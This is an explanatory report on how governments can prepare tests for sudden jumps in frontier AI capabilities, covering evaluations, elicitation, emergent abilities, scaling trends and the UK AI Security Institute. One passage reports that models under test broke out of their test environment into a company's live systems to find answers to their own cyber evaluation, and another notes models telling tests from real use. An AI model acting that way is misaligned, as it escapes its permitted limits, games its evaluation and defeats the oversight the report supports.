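# Government preparation for sudden jumps in frontier AI capabilities

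## Frontier models, capability tests and the argument from surprise

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability at the time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make some of the best-known ones, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Britain and the United States each set up a government body to test such models in 2023, and other countries followed. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 overview on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an institute of this kind. Much of the interest is in pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its public release. The case for preparing such tests early starts from the fact that a company can build, own and run a model without knowing everything it can do.

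### How developers make a model

Ordinary software follows instructions that programmers wrote, such as those for sorting a mailing list. Developers build a frontier model differently, in stages that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in some detail. The report is the second edition of a series that began with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England.

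The developer first gathers and filters an immense quantity of text, images and other data. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a number called a weight. During pre-training, the network receives billions or trillions of examples and a task such as predicting the next word. When it gets the word wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, or solutions to mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

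The developer chooses the data, the task and the rewards, and the model's abilities emerge as training adjusts its weights. A company that wants its model to be good at programming will reward it for good programs, but nobody specifies every skill individually, and related skills develop too. For example, a model that can find and repair a fault in a program has much of what it needs to exploit the fault. Developers also cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its finished weights. Bengio and colleagues describe the current techniques for tracing how a model arrives at its outputs as unreliable, so developers have to test the model to find out what it can do.

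### What testers do

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. The British government founded the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to minimise surprise from advances in AI. The institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes four kinds of test that UK AISI uses.

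In the cheapest test, a computer asks the model a set of questions and marks the answers. In agent evaluations, the testers give the model tools and a task with many steps. The institute often uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find a piece of data hidden in a target computer system. In red-teaming, human experts probe the model's abilities and safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies take so much time and care that the institute considers it impractical to run them for every danger.

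A score also depends on how hard the testers try to draw out a model's full ability. This work, called elicitation, uses better prompts, tools, further training or more computing time, and it can raise scores greatly. Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a security benchmark. After a project called Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have.

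Computing time matters more with newer models. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reported that the best models could complete longer cyber tasks when its researchers raised the budget for each task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. The length of task the models could complete four times out of five, measured by the time a skilled person would need, rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within the usual budget.

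A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too if the testers didn't find the right prompt or spend enough. Barnett and Thiergart therefore hold that evaluations set only lower bounds on ability.

Someone also has to decide in advance what action a given score should lead to. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend using training compute as a first filter to pick out the models worth examining, and capability levels as the trigger for extra safety measures. In principle they would prefer to set limits on risk itself, but they find risk estimates too unreliable to base the decision on.

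### The argument step by step

The argument for keeping test capacity ready has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A model can have abilities that neither its developer nor any government knows about before release.
2. Some such abilities could do serious harm.
3. Release can be hard to reverse.
4. Tests take a long time to build, often longer than the notice a government gets.
5. So a government that wants an answer in time must have its capacity in place before the worrying model appears.

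*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early statement of the argument's premise, that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and may go undetected. It called this the "unexpected capabilities problem". The paper observed that particular skills had improved abruptly from one model to the next while overall performance rose smoothly, though researchers dispute how real the abruptness is. The premise does not depend on abrupt improvement. The paper also points out that the range of possible tasks is too wide for anyone to test them all, and that abilities grow after release as users discover better prompts, attach tools and train the model further. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) notes that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. An ability that developed gradually can therefore still surprise a government if nobody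 has tested for it in the right way.

Anderljung and colleagues used the problem to argue for regulation, including safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences. The argument for test capacity is narrower, because a government can accept it without having the power to block a release.

The authors wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear capable enough of serious harm to meet their definition. In cybersecurity, the evidence has since become much harder to dismiss. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could detect severe flaws in all major web browsers and operating systems. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their closed test environment and into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS),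 a Washington think tank, reports that the models were looking for the answers to their own cyber evaluation. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models can provide such help.

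How hard a release is to reverse depends on its form. Reversing the release of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is close to impossible because the developer cannot recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Weights can also leak from a restricted release. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and Anderljung and colleagues recount that users had posted them on several websites within a week. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can switch the model off, so the premise that releases are hard to reverse is weaker for these models. It still holds in part because thieves may take the weights, competitors may train their own models on the outputs, and switching a model off does not undo harm that people have already done with it.

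People who build tests support the claim about building time. UK AISI designs its experiments, reviews them and drafts the form of the report before it receives the model. Some of the material needed for tests is also expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark. To build it responsibly, his team would have to buy details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Finished tests also have to be replaced, because a benchmark no longer separates the leading models once they all score 95%.

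To be ready for a sudden jump in capabilities, governments have to maintain their capacity to test models, not just buy it once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that public funders treat continuous evaluation as critical infrastructure, with sustained support instead of one-time grants. It adds that testing before release requires information security and trusted relationships with developers. Governments need to build that trust in advance, because it is hard to establish in the week a model arrives.

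The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the developer will hand the model over, since even excellent tests are of little use to a government without access to it. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that companies give outside testers access voluntarily, so the testers have to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Acting too early and acting too late

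Governments must decide whether to legislate before the dangers of a model are clear, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve from month to month, while evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Policymakers who act early may lock in rules that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks. Major laws usually take years to draft and pass, so even a well-founded rule can take effect after the models it was written for no longer matter.

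Their own February report shows how quickly the evidence goes out of date. It draws on work published before December 2025 and estimates that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July 2026, UK AISI's estimate for cyber tasks was 2 hours on the small budget and 14 hours on the large one. The tasks and methods differ, so the two reports' estimates can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, an official who relied on the February report that summer probably had an outdated view of what AI could do.

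Standing test capacity eases the dilemma because a government can pay for it early without committing itself to any particular rule. It also shortens the wait for evidence. But testers with little time or information can miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, which argues for better access. An overestimate could lead a government to restrict a harmless model, and so to act too early.

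### An illustration with numbers

Suppose building a set of tests takes *B* days, running them takes *R* days, and the developer gives the government *W* days' notice before release. A government that starts work only when the notice arrives gets the results *B* + *R* − *W* days after release. If the tests already exist, it gets them *R* − *W* days after release.

Let *B* be 180, *R* 30 and *W* 30.

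| Notice before release | Government starts when notified | Government has tests ready |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Answer 180 days after release | Answer on release day |
| 7 days | Answer 203 days after release | Answer 23 days after release |

Preparation saves 180 days in both rows, but that is not enough on short notice. In the bottom row, the prepared government learns what the model can do more than three weeks after the public gets access to it.

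Seven days is a plausible figure. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations. But Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. They add that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or rerun tests that failed. In July 2026 some testers told Axios that their time had shrunk from weeks to days.

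The example makes preparation look worse than it is because it treats the answer as arriving all at once. The AI Security Institute tests in tiers. The first consists of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. The second is one to two weeks of tests with manual elicitation. The third, for models that worry the testers, is several weeks of expert red-teaming and perhaps uplift studies. On a week's notice, a prepared team could have the first automated results by release day and deeper ones later. The early answer would be rough, since the institute attaches low accuracy and low confidence to the automated tier. The institute has also considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar version of the model, which would in effect lengthen *W*.

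The example is also too optimistic because it counts from release day, and things can go wrong before then. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, has argued that external release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. Such a model could also do damage during internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. If Hobbhahn is right, the notice that matters is notice of training, and governments get less of that than of release.

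### Dangers that nobody thought of

The recommendation to write tests in advance fits awkwardly with the premise that models surprise people, because people can only write tests for abilities they have already thought of. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this problem as "unknown unknown risks". Evaluators have to know which abilities to investigate, and a model that learned from very different material than any human did may be good at things no human would think to check. Their example is a language model trained partly on genetic data, which might spot biological threats that people miss. Industry practice supports their point to some extent, since the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes the kind of assessment its members do as a check for "prespecified capabilities".

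The objection applies only to some surprises. Many capability jumps, meaning gains that are larger or earlier than the people responsible expected, happen in areas already on the list of things to test for. Governments were testing for cyber abilities well before 2026, and a hacking test will reveal a model that is far better at hacking than anyone forecast, provided the test is hard enough and the computing budget large enough. Prepared tests cannot catch a kind of danger that is on nobody's list.

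A natural reply is that the staff, computers, security clearances and access agreements behind existing tests can all be turned to a new question. Some evidence suggests this works. UK AISI widened its list of topics during its first year, when its societal impacts team took up criminal misuse. It also uses "goal-based probing", in which an expert starts from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and explores how far the model can get by any route. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for studying small numbers of long, messy, real-world tasks closely. They had an AI agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent needed human help once, which could have been avoided, and they take the result as a sign that such exercises can give early warning of abilities that fixed benchmarks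 miss.

A standing team saves time, though it may still have an answer only after release. To extend the illustration, suppose the team can build a test for a new question in 40 days instead of 180, because it already has the people and machines. If the test takes 30 days to run and the government gets 30 days' notice of the release, the answer comes 40 days after release. A government starting from nothing would get it 140 days later than that.

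However, the 40 days begin only when somebody has thought of the question, and the reply is much weaker on this point. In open-ended probing, testers can use any method, but a person still chooses what outcome to look for. Experts who probe for ways to make money may find an unforeseen one, but they are less likely to find an unforeseen danger that has nothing to do with money. Red-teamers also usually try each scenario only once, so the testing is thin. Models are more often telling tests from real use, which Bengio and colleagues warn could let dangerous abilities go undetected. Some abilities may also be discovered only after wide release. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do.

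So the reply shows that a government can respond quickly, but mostly fails to show that it will be warned. This favours spending on skilled staff and a working channel of communication with the developer over a large bank of finished tests, which would be useless against a danger nobody had imagined. The staff and the channel also remain useful after release, when users are still finding out what the model can do and a government without access would have to learn about it from the news.

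## Experiments on whether abilities appear suddenly

People use the word "jump" for three kinds of event. In a threshold crossing, a model's skill improves at its usual pace until the model is good enough for some purpose, just as a learner driver who gets slightly better every week passes the test on a particular day. In a trend break, the pace increases, so a year brings as much progress as two or three years used to. In a late discovery, somebody finds an ability the model already had, perhaps by writing a better prompt or connecting a tool.

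An official who hears that a model can "suddenly" do something dangerous often won't know whether it crossed a threshold, broke from the earlier trend, or had an ability that testers discovered late. Each case calls for different preparations. Testers can anticipate a threshold crossing by measuring the underlying skill. After a trend break, old forecasts underestimate progress, so testers have to repeat their measurements often. Late discoveries call for people who keep looking for ways to draw out more of a model's abilities, including after its release. Since 2022, researchers have also argued about whether some abilities appear abruptly in a stronger sense, with no gradual improvement in the underlying skill.

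### Smooth loss and abrupt skills

The argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities for every correct next word in a body of text. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

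Loss falls very predictably as developers add computing power, data and parameters (also called weights). *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, pointed out that particular skills improve much less predictably, using examples from other developers' models. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%.

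A third example is less impressive. When Google roughly doubled a program-writing model from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, the share of its programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13%. That gain was larger than the one from the previous hundredfold increase in size, but most of its programs still failed.

Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's abilities to forecasting the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. Loss is an average over all the text, and three-digit addition is a tiny part of that text, so a model's ability to add can change a lot while its loss barely changes.

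Their paper also contains evidence that a model's abilities can go undiscovered until after it is built. The makers of a fantasy game called AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, the researchers found that larger language models were more usable as simple recommendation systems, with very little relevant training data. Nobody had built the models to make recommendations, so finding this ability depended on someone thinking to test for it.

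In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced "emergent" as the now-common term for abilities that appear abruptly. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. They plotted five model families' scores on eight tasks against the amount of computation used in training. Scores typically stayed near the level of guessing as computation grew by several factors of ten, and then rose well above it.

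One of the eight, Word in Context, tests whether a model understands what a word means in a particular sentence. Given a single example, even the full-size GPT-3 did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. Google then trained PaLM, which kept the same basic design, with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version scored well above chance. For anyone who commissions tests, the case shows that even a model's developers may attribute a failure to its design when more of the same training would fix it.

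### The scoring rule

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that the scoring rule creates many of the jumps. Under an exact-match rule, a nearly right answer scores zero, the same as nonsense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, notes that accuracy can jump while the probability the model gives to each correct word fragment rises smoothly.

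The addition results show how this could work. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model's chance of getting each one right is independent of the others. An overall score of 1% then means about 22% accuracy per digit, 8% means 43%, and 80% means 93%. The rise from 43% to 93% is still large, but it looks less sudden. It also took a thirteenfold increase in parameters, with no model measured in between. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) likewise observes that widely spaced points on a curve such as *x*<sup>*n*</sup> give an impression of a sudden rise that a linear score would not.

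*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes three ways Schaeffer and his co-authors tested the idea. They rescored three tasks for Google's LaMDA models with a different metric, and the signs of emergence disappeared. They then searched BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found no emergent abilities under most of its metrics. Finally, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly, which nobody had reported in those networks before.

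The survey expresses some reservations. The BIG-Bench search counted a case as emergent only if the gap between its best and worst scores was 100 times greater than the median difference, a criterion the survey calls debatable. The survey also lists tasks that still show a discontinuity after the metric is changed, including modular arithmetic and transliteration from the International Phonetic Alphabet.

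Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that exact matching on long answers may disguise gradual improvement. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that loss on the correct answers was already falling in small models whose scores had not risen. But they thought this explanation was incomplete for two reasons. Jumps also appeared in classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option and partial credit doesn't arise. They also could not use the smoother measure to predict how large a model had to be before its score would rise.

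*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) questioned the evidence from multiple-choice tests, where Schaeffer and his co-authors had used a smooth measure called the Brier score. This adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones, so lower is better. On a test with four options per question and the right answers spread evenly among them, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5. If it learns to put 25% on every option, the score halves to 0.75. Neither version does better than chance at answering the questions, yet the graph would show steady progress. A smooth curve can therefore also be an artefact of the scoring.

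The same work proposed plotting ability against loss instead of model size. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that work found performance on certain tasks starts to improve only once loss falls below a particular level, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics. The mirage argument therefore works best for long answers that are marked either entirely right or entirely wrong. The case for abruptness is stronger for multiple-choice tests, but researchers have not settled the question.

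### Ten steps in a row

A government doesn't need to wait for researchers to settle whether abilities appear suddenly, because gradual improvement is enough to cause a surprise. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model completes each one with probability *p*. If the steps are independent and all must succeed, the probability of completing the task is *p*<sup>10</sup>.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
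|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts success on the whole task from 0.1% to 35%. Going from 0.5 to 0.7 adds less than 3 percentage points, while going from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32. A tester who ran the full task 20 times with *p* at 0.5 or 0.7 might well see no successes.

A researcher who wants to understand training has good reason to prefer the smooth measure. But a government worried about a break-in to a power company's network cares about the whole task, because an attack that completes only nine of ten steps may do no harm. The all-or-nothing score that Schaeffer and his co-authors criticised is therefore the right one for measuring damage, but it gives poor early warning. Testers can get that warning by scoring each step separately. They would then have seen the same gain of 0.2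 in both halves, and could have estimated when the all-or-nothing score would start to climb.

A model becomes dangerous sooner if attackers can try repeatedly. At *p* = 0.5 the model succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. An attacker who can make 1,000 cheap, independent tries without being noticed has a 62% chance of at least one success, but a test with ten tries per task would almost certainly have recorded none.

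The same arithmetic explains why small gains in reliability let a model finish much longer tasks. A model that gets 90% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. At 99% the figure is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview with the researcher, gives falling error rates per step as one reason progress feels sudden. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a similar impression of the coding models from November 2025. He thought incremental gains had tipped them "across an invisible capability line".

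The *p*<sup>10</sup> estimate assumes that the steps are independent, but success rates on real tasks can be higher or lower. A model that can detect and fix its own mistakes will do better than *p*<sup>10</sup>, while a model that cannot do one of the steps will always fail the task, however good it is at the other nine. Suppose a model succeeds 95% of the time on each of nine steps and always fails the tenth. If the next model also reaches 95% on the tenth step, the success rate for the whole task rises from 0% to about 60% in a single release. The average step score would have given very little warning of this jump, so testers also need to know which step is the obstacle and how close models are to managing it.

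### What developers and users add after pretraining

The 2022 experiments mostly compared models of different sizes. Much of the progress since has come from changing what happens after pretraining, and some of the gains are large.

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer, is an early case of an ability discovered after training. Wei and colleagues report that it beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only for models of around 100 billion parameters or more. When researchers discovered the technique, the largest existing models became better at such problems without retraining. Rehearsing on a small model would have missed this improvement, because anyone who tried the technique on one would have concluded that it was useless.

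Further training can lower the model size at which an ability appears. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters before it could add four- and five-digit numbers from a plain prompt. When other researchers trained LaMDA models to write their working on a "scratchpad", the method began to help with eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters. GPT-3 had used about 3,500 times as much training computation as that scratchpad model. The comparison is rough, because the model families differ and "began to help" is well short of mastery. Still, it is a reason not to treat any threshold of size or computation as a property of the ability itself.

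The clearest measured gain since then comes from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for correct solutions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. They scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index, and Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. On a similar index maintained by the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from 147 for o3 in April 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. If the two sets of scores are comparable, post-training added the equivalent of nearly two years of progress at that later pace.

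OpenAI's record over a longer period fits this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. It concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

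Testers who restrict a model too much can miss gains like these. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures and found it in three, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The fourth, from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed steady progress. On that benchmark a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such conditions. A government that tested only in this way would have seen no sign of the acceleration. A test team therefore needs enough money and engineering skill to equip a model at least as well as a determined user would. It should also retest models already in use when somebody publishes a better technique.

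### Forecasts from small models and past trends

Developers forecast loss well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can predict a model's strength after pretraining. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, worked on the early research that established how loss falls with scale. Predicting a particular ability from loss is much harder. If the tipping points are real, someone who knew the level of loss at which an ability appears could watch a new model approach it, but so far researchers have found these levels by studying models that had already passed them. Mowshowitz's article quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky complaining about OpenAI's loss figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

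This is a problem for laws that use computation as a proxy for ability. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that regulators had relied on scaling laws to predict roughly what kind of advance a training run would bring. He warned that the link between training computation and ability would weaken if companies found other ways to improve their models, as they were then doing with reasoning. The comparison of GPT-4o with o3 supports his warning.

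An alternative is to extend past trends. The best-known trend is METR's "time horizon", which measures task length in human working time, as UK AISI's cyber tests do. METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every 7 months. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes a later update in which the horizon doubled about every 3.5 months for newer models. An official using the old rate would expect models to handle tasks 8 times as long after 21 months, compared with 64 times as long at the new rate.

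Other measures also show that progress sped up in 2024, though by different amounts. Epoch AI estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on its own index from April of that year, and by 40% on METR's time horizon from October. Nobody could have predicted these trend breaks from the earlier data.

The rate at which METR's time horizons double is now fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error in the task times as large as the usual spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

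Moving from benchmarks to ordinary work is a bigger problem. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared an extrapolation of METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google reported about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's November 2026 update also found that models were weak at work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

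Naam's correction should reassure a government more about some abilities than others. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and software exploits are fairly easy to check this way because an exploit either works or it doesn't. A trend from coding benchmarks may therefore be a poor guide to how soon AI will run a research department, but a better guide to how soon it will find flaws in software.

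Forecasting is also more useful when done during training. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, recommends estimating a model's abilities at checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training, to see whether progress is following expectations. A government would need the developer's cooperation, but it would learn of a surprise before the model was finished.

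### The acceleration in pretraining loss

In early 2025, Caputo cited reports that progress from pretraining was stalling, but noted that some researchers disagreed. OpenAI has since published figures that show how quickly the outlook changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's loss record and argued that developers should use loss to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

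Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines to the data, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In terms of Raschka's example, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next word fragment grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also included in its chart.

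This appears to be a large trend break, though its size depends on the method. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz's article reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small.

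gw (2026) raises a different objection, accepting the numbers but disputing what they mean. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it benefit all at once from two years of ordinary research and from computing power it had not been able to use well. If so, OpenAI was catching up, and the steep line need not continue. The timing fits this explanation, and Anthropic's record gives it some support. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports METR's view that it also steepened in 2026, but less clearly, perhaps because it had been less flat beforehand.

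Techkoll reports that two broad measures of ability, Epoch AI's index and METR's own capability index, did not speed up at the corresponding time. Three METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, so benchmark scores can rise with little change in loss, as they did from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI may have shifted its balance between lowering loss and improving the use of long outputs. This is a hypothesis in a research note, and METR describes such notes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

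Separate evidence points to acceleration at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study which estimated that abilities there had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The study attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist, writing in a LessWrong thread from 2024, offers a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace when it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit in late 2025.

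Whichever explanation is right, a government could not have predicted the date of either break from published data, and it learned of OpenAI's about nine months afterwards. Governments therefore have reason to obtain such figures privately and regularly. Loss is available as soon as pretraining ends, before post-training and release, so a test team that saw an unexpectedly low figure could set aside time to test the model. The team still would not know what to test for, and an ordinary figure would not rule out a jump in abilities, because loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds.

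### From under 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

Scores on a single test can rise much faster than any of these trends. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. Its paper of the same name reported that people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard set-up.

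Most of this looks like a threshold crossing. A score near zero doesn't show how close a model is to success, just as the ten-step task looked hopeless at both 50% and 70% per step. The broad indexes also show no break around the time that loss began to fall faster, which supports this interpretation, although two sets of scores eight months apart can't rule out a change of pace. The gap between 70.3% and 100% comes from elicitation. Testers who had used only the standard set-up would have reported that the model failed nearly a third of the test, when it could do all of it with better support.

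A test like this is most informative while models score in the middle of its range, and ARC-AGI-3 scores passed through that range in eight months or less. A team that needs 180 days to build a test would have had to start on a successor by about May, two months after ARC-AGI-3 launched. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's judgement that abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

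## Britain's AI Security Institute, founded to minimise surprise

Britain set up the first state-backed organisation for the safety of advanced AI. The government launched a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, that November, the month of the Bletchley Park summit. The government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" as AI advanced quickly and unpredictably.

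### Why the government wanted its own testers

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that the release of ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment for humanity". The Soviet Union had shocked Western governments in 1957 by putting the first satellite into orbit. Donelan's point was that ChatGPT, though made by an American company rather than a rival state, had also caught people unprepared.

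The government was also unwilling to rely on developers' reports about their own models. In 2023 most tests of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them. The tests followed no common standard, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the results.

Some tests also require secret knowledge. To grade a model's advice on making a chemical weapon, an evaluator has to know what would work, and governments guard that information closely. The UK government concluded that only governments could run evaluations on national security. Of the arguments for a state tester, this one has probably held up best. Organisations such as METR can now check some of what developers report, but a private tester can't easily run a test that takes classified information to grade.

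The AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and ministers gave it no power over companies. It does not declare models safe and is not responsible for release decisions. On its first anniversary it repeated that its tests were not "government safety certificates". A certificate would have promised too much, since the government accepted from the start that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities. The institute's lack of power probably made developers more willing to cooperate, because a company risks little by showing a model to people who cannot block it. But it also means that testers who find something alarming can only report it.

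### How the institute tests a model

The UK AI Security Institute gets models by agreement. At Bletchley, developers and governments agreed on testing, and the institute says pre-deployment testing had begun by February 2024. It looks for models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In its first year it used training computation as a rough guide, and it acknowledged that this could miss risky systems. Developers have since made large gains after pretraining, which is a reason to take that concern seriously.

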